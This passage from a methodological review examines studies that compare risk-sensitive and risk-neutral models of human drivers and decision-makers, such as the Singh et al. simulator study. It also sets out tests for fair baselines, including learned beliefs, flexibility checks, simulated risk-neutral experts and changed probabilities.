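Participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths (roughly 25 metres) behind the leader, had the largest improvement in predicted distance. In this driver's fitted envelope, the leader has a probability of about 0.5 to 0.85 of slowing down and a low probability of speeding up. The true probability of slowing down was 0.3, outside that range. Dislike of a known risk would widen the envelope around the true probabilities without excluding them, so the fit suggests that participant 2 also had a mistaken belief about the leader.

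The risk-sensitive model's advantage was clearest when the cars were close. In one segment with a gap of less than four car lengths, the model gave braking a probability of about 0.89, and the driver braked. The benchmark spread its probability widely and predicted trajectories that would have closed the gap further.

The benchmark did noticeably better in four segments, all with the cars five or six lengths apart. In two of them the risk-sensitive model predicted braking about one stage too early. In the third it predicted too little acceleration, and in the fourth too little braking. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting and suggest collecting more training data. They also argue that the errors matter less because there was little danger of a collision at the time.

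Participant 5 had almost the opposite envelope, with a very low probability that the leader slows down and a wide range for the probability that it speeds up. Predictions of distance and forward speed improved by 13% to 14%. According to Singh and colleagues, uncertainty about the leader's acceleration made this driver brake early to keep a safe distance. It isn't obvious why, because a leader that speeds up widens the gap, and a driver who thinks the leader won't slow down has less reason to brake. Better predictions of what participant 5 does don't make the envelope a reliable description of what participant 5 was worried about.

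Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths. The fitted envelope was narrow and showed no bias towards any manoeuvre. The two models predicted distance and forward speed about equally well. We would expect this for a risk-neutral driver, since the benchmark is a special case of the risk-sensitive model.

### Could different cost weights explain the caution?

Singh and colleagues use the fitted weights of participants 2 and 5 to argue that adjusting the costs can't replace a risk measure. The table shows the four weights that mainly affect forward movement.

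| Cost feature | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, benchmark | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Too far behind | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Different speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Abrupt acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

Participant 2's weights are very similar in the two models, but the predictions differ substantially, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the improvement must come from the risk measure. For participant 5, they say the improvement needed both different weights and a risk measure. They believe the two cases clearly show the limits of a risk-neutral model with adjusted costs.

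To explain a cautious driver, a risk-neutral observer should have to raise the weight on being too close, just as the observer in the earlier example had to raise the braking cost from 10 to 50. Participant 5's weight is, as expected, two and a half times as large in the benchmark as in the risk-sensitive model, but participant 2's is about half as large. The comparison shows that the benchmark's fitted weights failed to reproduce these two people's driving. It is weaker evidence that no risk-neutral costs could have done so, because Singh and colleagues tried only one set of features.

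### An earlier driving game

Majumdar and colleagues had already compared the two approaches in a simpler game with a joystick, also with ten participants. Every two seconds, the leader chose among five speed settings. It kept its normal speed with probability 0.65, moved sideways with probability 0.3, and sped up or slowed down with probability 0.025 each. The leader slowed down less than once a minute on average, so participants had little experience of this dangerous manoeuvre.

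A timer on the screen counted down to each manoeuvre. One very cautious participant dropped well behind the leader just before the timer ran out, then closed the gap once the leader had chosen. The risk-neutral model didn't predict this and consistently underestimated the participant's distance from the leader. The risk-sensitive model predicted the movement but still underestimated its size. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the participant may have imagined the leader could slow down more sharply than it could.

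They fitted the envelope with the half-space method, so both models in this study were perfect optimisers without a Boltzmann policy. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better for eight of the ten participants, reducing error by up to about 30%. But for participant 9 its error was 11.6, compared with 5.6 for the risk-neutral model. Across all ten participants, the average errors were therefore almost equal, at 5.9 for the risk-sensitive model and 6.0 for the risk-neutral model. Without participant 9, the averages were 5.2 and 6.0.

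Participant 9's fitted envelope covered nearly every possible distribution, so the model predicted that this participant would always prepare for the worst case. Majumdar and colleagues say the model may have needed more training data for this participant. Sideways errors were about 2.8 for both models, as the researchers expected in a game where the danger was ahead.

### Choosing manoeuvres that reveal more

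An observer who controls the leader can choose informative manoeuvres instead of waiting for them. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to do this for the half-space method. Each demonstration cuts the envelope in a direction that depends on the costs of the driver's action under each disturbance. If earlier cuts already cover that direction, the new one may remove nothing.

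For each manoeuvre the leader could perform next, the observer simulates possible driver actions and calculates the directions of the resulting cuts. It then compares these with the directions of earlier useful cuts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. A manoeuvre's score is minus the total similarity, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. With one earlier cut, a manoeuvre that leads to a cut in the opposite direction is therefore exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as one that repeats the earlier direction.

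Chen and colleagues tested the method on six simulated experts, with 30 runs of 100 demonstrations for each. Prediction errors fell faster with chosen disturbances than with random ones, and varied less from run to run. The original method also converged, but some runs were slow because many demonstrations were redundant.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to follow a car in a driving simulator. Every four seconds, the lead car randomly kept its speed, sped up or slowed down. Participants tended to change their driving style between runs, so the researchers didn't compare chosen and random manoeuvres directly. Instead, they checked afterwards whether their method would have favoured the manoeuvres that led to useful cuts.

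Chen and colleagues present results for a risk-seeking participant whose most useful demonstration came at the 25th manoeuvre. The participant kept going fast while the gap was shrinking, which implied a low expected probability that the leader would slow down. At that point the method would have given speeding up, the manoeuvre it favoured, a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.4 under the random scheme. This is very little evidence that the method would save time with people. The study also has no risk-neutral comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may revise their view of the risks as they watch the leader, whereas the method assumes a fixed envelope.

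### When people know the costs

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared two models of people's choices. One was a Boltzmann policy based on expected reward, which is the risk-neutral model for a single decision. The other was a Boltzmann policy based on cumulative prospect theory, which changes the weights of probabilities as well as those of gains and losses. It typically gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The study specified the payoffs, whereas a driving instruction such as "follow closely but don't crash" leaves people to decide how bad a crash would be.

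In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping would mean a late fee, and running a red light would mean a $500 ticket. Kwon and colleagues varied the time allowed, how they described the odds, and whether the probability of the light turning red was 0.95 or 0.05. Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when that probability was 0.05 and accelerating was better on average. When the expected payoffs were far apart, people chose the better option in 93% of trials.

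Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted choices, so a lower score is better. The average was −5.7 for the risk-aware model and −3.3 for the risk-neutral one. All of the advantage came from the cases with a 0.05 probability of a red light. The researchers report a highly significant difference, with 239 degrees of freedom, but this number seems to come from the 30 random samples they drew of each model's parameters in each of eight conditions. The test therefore doesn't measure how reliably the result would extend to other people.

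The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the risk-neutral model scored −1.3.

The risk-neutral model could hardly have scored better than it did. Whatever the value of β, it must give at least half the probability to the option with the higher expected payoff. If about 85% of people chose the stable tower, an even split, the closest the model can get to their choices, would score −1.3. The risk-aware model's near-perfect score isn't surprising, because it has five more parameters and Kwon and colleagues scored it on the same choices they used to fit it. People's choices are more informative than the scores, but they don't show how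 risk-averse anyone was, because under CVaR anyone with α below 0.988 would choose the stable tower.

Ten people then built towers with the real robot, and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the risk-neutral model, it often reached for the cup that the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, people finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. People also rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient, though their preference for working with it was only marginally significant. Correctly predicting a risk-averse choice can help a robot, but any model that predicted the stable tower would have helped too.

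The driving and cup-stacking studies involved only single decisions. In grid-world experiments, Kwon and colleagues found that the risk-aware model also predicted sequences of human actions more accurately than the risk-neutral one. They warn that the risk-aware model's extra parameters could lead to overfitting when there isn't much data.

### Changing the noise while the costs stay fixed

A stronger test changes the amount of randomness while keeping the costs fixed. In the earlier example of a driver correcting for gusts of wind, a risk-sensitive driver with η = 0.5 and a risk-neutral driver with a higher cost for being off-centre both corrected two-thirds of the error. If the variance of the gusts fell from 1 to 0.2, the risk-neutral driver would still correct two-thirds of the error, but the risk-sensitive driver would correct only 53%.

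Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, ran a test of this kind with six people. Each person moved a hand left or right to push a randomly drifting ball towards the centre of a line, which the ball crossed after one second. The penalty was the squared distance from the centre plus a weight times the squared force used, and people saw the total after every trial. The researchers used two levels of noise and two values of the weight.

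The researchers estimated how strongly each person corrected the ball's position shortly before it reached the line. When the penalty on force was low, five of the six people made significantly stronger corrections with more noise, as a risk-averse model predicts. Four did so when the penalty was high. For five of the six, the estimates of risk aversion were consistent across the two penalties.

This is better evidence of risk aversion than a good fit to one driving task is. The risk-neutral correction is the same at every level of noise, so neither a mistaken belief about the size of the noise nor a fixed private penalty for missing the centre could explain the change. Nagengast and colleagues also checked whether people had failed to adjust to a change in the sensitivity of the controls, or were trying to make the ball hit the line at a right angle, and found no support for either explanation.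 The main limitation is the small number of people.

*Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration* reports that people combined uncertain information as a risk-neutral model predicts when their responses had no cost. When responses had a cost, people biased them, and the bias grew with the uncertainty and vanished when the feedback was clear.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) compared models on a longer problem, an investment game that people played in a brain scanner. Each model learns the values of actions by trial and error and then uses a Boltzmann policy. The risk-sensitive version scores gambles by giving different weights to results that are better and worse than expected, a method Ratliff and Mazumdar later adopted.

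Shen and colleagues compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Compared with the risk-neutral model, the risk-sensitive model scored 500 points lower and an expected-utility model only 23 points lower. Most people were risk-averse about better-than-expected results and risk-seeking about worse-than-expected ones, a pattern CVaR can't describe because it never values a gamble above its average. The risk-neutral model fitted one group reasonably well because its members behaved much like risk-neutral agents.

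### Real traffic and newer studies

Recordings from real roads avoid a simulator's artificial setting, but researchers can't ask the recorded drivers about their costs or set the odds they face. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) studied 67 roundabout encounters in which one driver had to decide whether to merge in front of another or wait. They first learned the costs with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, then fitted two parameters of cumulative prospect theory to the drivers' decisions.

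The fitted model predicted 95.45% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a rule based on which car would arrive first. These percentages could come from as few as 22 test cases, in which case the model got only three more decisions right than the rule did. A neural network scored 97% when fragments of the same encounter appeared in both the training and test data, but only 65% when Sun and colleagues tested it on new encounters.

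Under the fitted parameters, a 10% probability counts as about 17% and a 90% probability as about 76%, which resembles the pattern economists find in gambling experiments. However, the printed formula takes the weight for the outcome in which the other car yields and applies it to the outcome in which it doesn't. Unless this is a misprint, the estimate is hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues also didn't test the model without the distorted probabilities, so the study doesn't show how much prospect theory added to a risk-neutral account.

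Newer comparisons on people are scarce, and much of the later work uses simulated people. In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) found that a risk-sensitive method recovered rewards more accurately than a risk-neutral one, but the simulated agents followed the risk-sensitive model. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated users who compared a robot's possible actions in a crowd. A learner that assumed prospect theory chose better actions than one that assumed expected utility when the users followed cumulative prospect theory. It did worse when they followed expected utility, because it had more parameters to estimate from the same data. Tung and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

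## When is the risk-neutral model a fair baseline?

The risk-neutral model is a fair baseline if the risk-sensitive model differs only in how it scores uncertain costs, and if the expert knew the probabilities the baseline uses. Researchers can ensure the first condition when they fit the models, but the second depends on the expert. An expert who was wrong about those probabilities can look risk-averse.

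The two models don't start level, because the expectation is itself a risk measure. The risk-sensitive model can always copy the benchmark by choosing the expectation and the same cost weights, so its best likelihood on the training data is at least as high, whatever the expert is like. (The search can still stop at a worse local maximum. Starting it from the benchmark's estimates prevents this.)

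Testing on new data removes this advantage. As a rough rule for smooth models, each unnecessary parameter raises the log-likelihood by about 0.5 on the training data and lowers it by about 0.5 on new data of the same size. By the same reasoning, a model with eight unnecessary parameters would predict a risk-neutral expert's new choices better than the benchmark only about one time in ten. The rule isn't exact for a risk envelope, because the expectation lies at the edge of what the envelope can represent, where the upper and lower limits on each probability meet.

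But a risk-sensitive model can predict new data better for reasons other than the experts' attitude to risk. If both models are wrong about something else, such as how far ahead drivers look, a flexible risk measure may partly make up for the error.

### What the two models should share

A fair comparison gives both models the same cost features, list of actions, planning horizon and softmin, since changing any of these can affect the predictions as much as a risk measure does. In the earlier two-stage drive, the risk-neutral driver stays close with probability 0.781. A benchmark with a one-stage horizon would predict 0.881, because it would leave out the cost that follows if the leader brakes. A two-stage risk-sensitive model would then predict the driver's choices better than the benchmark even if the driver were risk-neutral.

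Each model also needs its own fitted cost weights and β. Suppose a risk-neutral driver has the usual costs of (0, 10, 2) but is unusually reliable, with β = 2, and so stays close 88.1% of the time. A risk-neutral benchmark with β fixed at 1 predicts 73.1%. A risk-sensitive model with β fixed at 1 can match the driver exactly by lowering the probability of braking to 0. It would win the comparison while wrongly describing a reliable driver as optimistic.

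The scores have to be comparable too. Lazzati and Metelli told the 15 people in their five-step task all the probabilities and rewards, so nobody had to guess the odds. They tried several utility functions, assuming each time that the function was the person's own, and calculated how far the person's plan fell short of the best plan under it. The average shortfall was 28% for the risk-neutral function, 13% for a risk-averse square root and 45% for a risk-seeking square.

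These figures are weaker evidence of risk aversion than they look, because taking square roots shrinks almost any shortfall. A plan that earns 72% of the best plan's money for certain falls short by 28% in money, by 15% after taking square roots and by 48% after squaring. The change of scale could therefore account for most of the difference. Comparing how much probability each model assigns to the choices people made would avoid this problem.

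Finally, the interval around the result should come from the variation between people, because fifty segments from one drive are still evidence about only one driver.

### Poor places to look for a difference

If the outcome is nearly certain, the risk measure barely changes the predictions. Suppose the leader brakes on one stretch in a thousand instead of one in ten. Staying close then scores 0.01 under the expectation and 0.05 under CVaR at 0.2, and the predicted probabilities of staying close are 0.880 and 0.875. An observer would need more than 40,000 choices to tell the two models apart reliably, so an equally good fit on such a task is no evidence that the expert is risk-neutral.

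If the risk-sensitive method wins on such a task, its advantage must come from something other than how it handles risk. Wu and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot tasks with no random penalties in the reward. It beat ValueDICE, the risk-neutral method, by 7,779 to 4,935 on HalfCheetah and by 4,570 to 3,191 on Walker2D, although ValueDICE's scores varied widely between runs. They present this as a sign that their method is general. The result also suggests that some of the method's lead on the risky versions of these tasks has nothing to do with risk.

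Their test of the separate components supports the same conclusion. CVaR needs an estimate of the whole distribution of returns. When they estimated only the average return instead, the rescaled score fell from 1 to 0.67. Removing the dominance loss lowered the score much more.

The trajectory-level model is a poor baseline for the opposite reason. When outcomes are uncertain, it is too easy to beat because it predicts that drivers will take more risks than a risk-neutral driver does. For 40 choices by a risk-neutral driver with the usual costs, the risk-neutral model would typically make the data about 15 times as probable as the trajectory-level model does. A researcher who used the trajectory-level model as "the maximum-entropy baseline" would conclude that this driver was cautious.

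### A ladder of baselines

Fitting simpler models between the benchmark and a full risk envelope shows where an improvement comes from. The table is for four possible disturbances, as in the driving study, where the envelope has an upper and a lower limit on each disturbance's probability.

| Model | Parameters for beliefs and risk | Compare with | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
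| Expectation, true probabilities | 0 | – | – |
| Expectation, one learned belief | 3 | Expectation, true probabilities | The expert's beliefs differ from the true odds |
| CVaR, true probabilities | 1 | Expectation, true probabilities | The expert is cautious, if the expert knows the odds |
| CVaR around a learned belief | 4 | Expectation, one learned belief | The expert is cautious in a way that no single belief explains |
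| Full envelope | 8 | CVaR around a learned belief | The pattern of caution is more complicated |

All of these are special cases of the full envelope. When the upper and lower limits are equal, the envelope contains only one belief. Using only the four upper limits is equivalent to CVaR around a learned belief. For example, upper limits of 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 add up to 1.5. Dividing each by 1.5 gives the belief (0.27, 0.2, 0.4, 0.13), and α is 1/1.5, or 0.67.

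The earlier risk-neutral driver, who believes that the leader brakes half the time, illustrates what goes wrong without the learned belief. The observer knows the costs and watches this driver choose between staying close and hanging back, and between changing lanes early and hanging back.

| Model | Probability of staying close | Probability of changing lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation, true probabilities | 0.731 | 0.168 |
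| Expectation, belief of 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.5 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.119 |

The driver's behaviour matches the middle row. A full envelope fits it perfectly by setting both limits on braking to 0.5, and beats the benchmark by a wide margin. An observer who compared only those two models would wrongly attribute the better fit to risk aversion. The learned-belief model fits just as well, so adding it to the comparison would reveal the mistake. If the driver used CVaR, no single belief could reproduce both choices, and the learned-belief model would not fit as well.

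### How much could the larger model have fitted anyway?

Counting parameters is a poor way to measure a model's flexibility. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, suggest fitting the model to random data that obey a few basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less, and measuring how much of a simple baseline's error the model removes. If the model does well on almost any such data, its success with real people is less impressive.

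One study tested prospect theory on 8,906 reports of the sure amount that people considered as good as a gamble. The baseline was the risk-neutral prediction, the gamble's expected value. On new data, the average squared error was 98.32 for the baseline and 63.75 for prospect theory, and the best achievable was about 61.87. Prospect theory therefore removed 95% of the removable error, but it also removed 71% on random data.

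| Free parameters | Error removed, real people | Error removed, random data |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money and two for probabilities | 95% | 71% |
| Two for probabilities | 91% | 51% |
| Value of money and one for probabilities | 84% | 57% |
| Value of money only | 18% | 19% |

The model in the last row describes people who know the odds but value extra money less as they get more. It does no better on data from real people than on random data. Most of the real improvement comes from the parameters that distort probabilities. The two models with two parameters each are not equally flexible.

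The random-data figure depends on how the researcher generates the data. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied how they generated it, the share of error removed ranged from 59% to 83%. For a risk envelope, a researcher could generate random driving choices and measure how often the envelope beats the risk-neutral benchmark on them.

Even a test on new data uses parameters fitted to the same people or the same experiment. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead takes a theory's parameters from values that earlier research considers plausible. With these values, prospect theory kept 66% of the predictive improvement it achieves when fitted, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes, kept only 3%.

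A researcher could apply the same idea to drivers by estimating a risk measure from nine of them and using it to predict the tenth, refitting only the tenth driver's cost weights and β. If the risk measure still improves the predictions, it has captured something that drivers share. If it doesn't, the drivers may just differ from one another, so this test can supplement the individual fits but not replace them.

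### Simulating risk-neutral experts

Researchers can measure a spurious gain directly by simulating experts who are known to be risk-neutral. They fit the benchmark to each person, use it to simulate training and test drives of the same length as the real ones, and then fit both models to the simulated drives. Repeating this many times shows how much the risk-sensitive model improves on the benchmark when nobody is averse to risk. The improvement on the real drives should be clearly larger than this.

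This check doesn't depend on the rule for smooth models, so the envelope's edges and kinks aren't a problem. It also accounts for errors in the fitting procedure, as long as the researcher uses the same procedure on the simulated drives.

The simulated experts should include some who are risk-neutral but have mistaken beliefs or a different β, because the test is too easy if the benchmark's other assumptions all hold. It is also worth simulating risk-averse experts. If the method often fails to detect them from a minute of driving, a small difference between the models on real drives is weak evidence about whether the drivers are risk-averse.

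### Testing after the probabilities change

A model that has learned someone's attitude to risk should still work when the odds change. Success on one set of odds doesn't guarantee this. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared how well economic models and flexible machine-learning algorithms predict how people value gambles. The algorithms did better when the training and test data came from the same setting, but the economic models did better when the setting changed.

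For drivers, the researcher would fit every model on the ladder to their behaviour with one leader, tell them that the odds have changed, and predict their behaviour with a new leader without refitting. The costs have to stay the same. The earlier experiment with a drifting ball comes close to this design.

This test also exposes a gap in the full envelope, which has fixed limits and no rule for how they change when the true probabilities change. Participant 2's limits on the probability of the leader slowing down were about 0.5 and 0.85. If the true probability fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the limits might stay where they are, or they might shrink in proportion, to about 0.17 and 0.28. The two assumptions predict very different driving. CVaR around the true probabilities includes such a rule, because it multiplies each probability by at most 1/α. For the full envelope, the researcher should choose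 the rule before seeing the new drives, since choosing it afterwards would be refitting.

### Auditing the driving study

Singh and colleagues met many of these conditions. Both models used the same six cost features and the same list of control sequences, taken from each driver's own recording. They refitted the cost weights for the benchmark, tested on a separate minute of driving, and set the benchmark to plan two stages ahead because it performed better that way.

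The risk-sensitive model had eight extra parameters and only one minute of training data, a weakness that Singh and colleagues acknowledge. But overfitting can't explain why the model predicted the distance to the leader better for all ten drivers. By the rough rule above, eight useless parameters would have improved the predictions for about one driver in ten. The benchmark must have had a systematic flaw, and risk neutrality is only one possible cause.

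The most serious alternative explanation is that drivers may have misjudged the leader's probabilities. Singh and colleagues never told participants these probabilities, yet the benchmark assumed that everyone knew them. Even a driver who counted every manoeuvre for a minute could easily have been wrong. In a run of 40 manoeuvres, a manoeuvre with a probability of 0.3 will usually occur between 16% and 44% of the time. The envelope could learn each driver's belief, but the benchmark had to use the true probabilities.

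Singh and colleagues reply that participants could build a mental model of the leader during the training phase, so the task may count as having known risks. That is a reason to let the benchmark learn the mental model too. They also argue that adjusting the cost weights can't replace a risk measure, but that argument doesn't address beliefs. They didn't fit a risk-neutral model with one learned belief. For participant 2, whose envelope excludes the true probability of braking, such a model might have recovered much of the 22% improvement.

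The features may also have favoured the risk-sensitive model, even though both models used them. Both distance penalties are zero at 2.5 metres, so if the leader is perfectly predictable and keeps a steady speed, the optimal position is almost touching its bumper. Neither model can represent a driver who simply prefers a 10-metre gap. Only the risk-sensitive model can imitate this driver, by assigning a higher probability to the leader braking. Singh and colleagues say that performance on the test drives supported their choice of features, but adding a feature for a preferred gap would be a better check.

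The benchmark may also have been at a disadvantage because the error measure penalises a model for spreading its probability. The published fitting procedure adjusts the cost weights and the envelope but not β, and the weights must add up to 1. This limits how sharp the benchmark's predictions can become, whereas the risk-sensitive model can sharpen its predictions by using the envelope to increase the differences between scores.

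The published results also don't include confidence intervals. The ten improvements in distance average 10.6%, and a standard 95% interval based on the variation between drivers runs from about 6% to 15%. That interval excludes zero, but it doesn't account for all the drivers having followed the same sequence of manoeuvres.

The sideways results are harder to explain by risk aversion. A better account of risk should have helped most with the distance ahead, where the danger was. But for participant 10, the improvement was 21.4% in sideways position and 10.1% in distance. Across all ten drivers, the distance improvement was on average 0.4 percentage points smaller than the sideways one, with an interval from 5 points smaller to 4 points larger.

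Singh and colleagues point out that the sideways errors were tiny, so even a 21% reduction is less than 10 centimetres. Each control sequence also combines steering with acceleration, so a model that correctly predicts braking may get the steering right as a by-product. The sideways results therefore suggest that part of the gain may have another source, but they don't prove it.

Finally, both models in the experiments used a Boltzmann-weighted average instead of the standard softmin. This treats the models alike in form, but in the two-stage drive it changed the CVaR driver's choices more than the risk-neutral driver's, so the size of the improvement might be different with the softmin.

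Singh and colleagues published their data and code, so other researchers could fit the learned-belief baseline, estimate β, add a preferred gap and simulate risk-neutral drivers without recruiting new participants. Only the test with changed probabilities would need new driving data.
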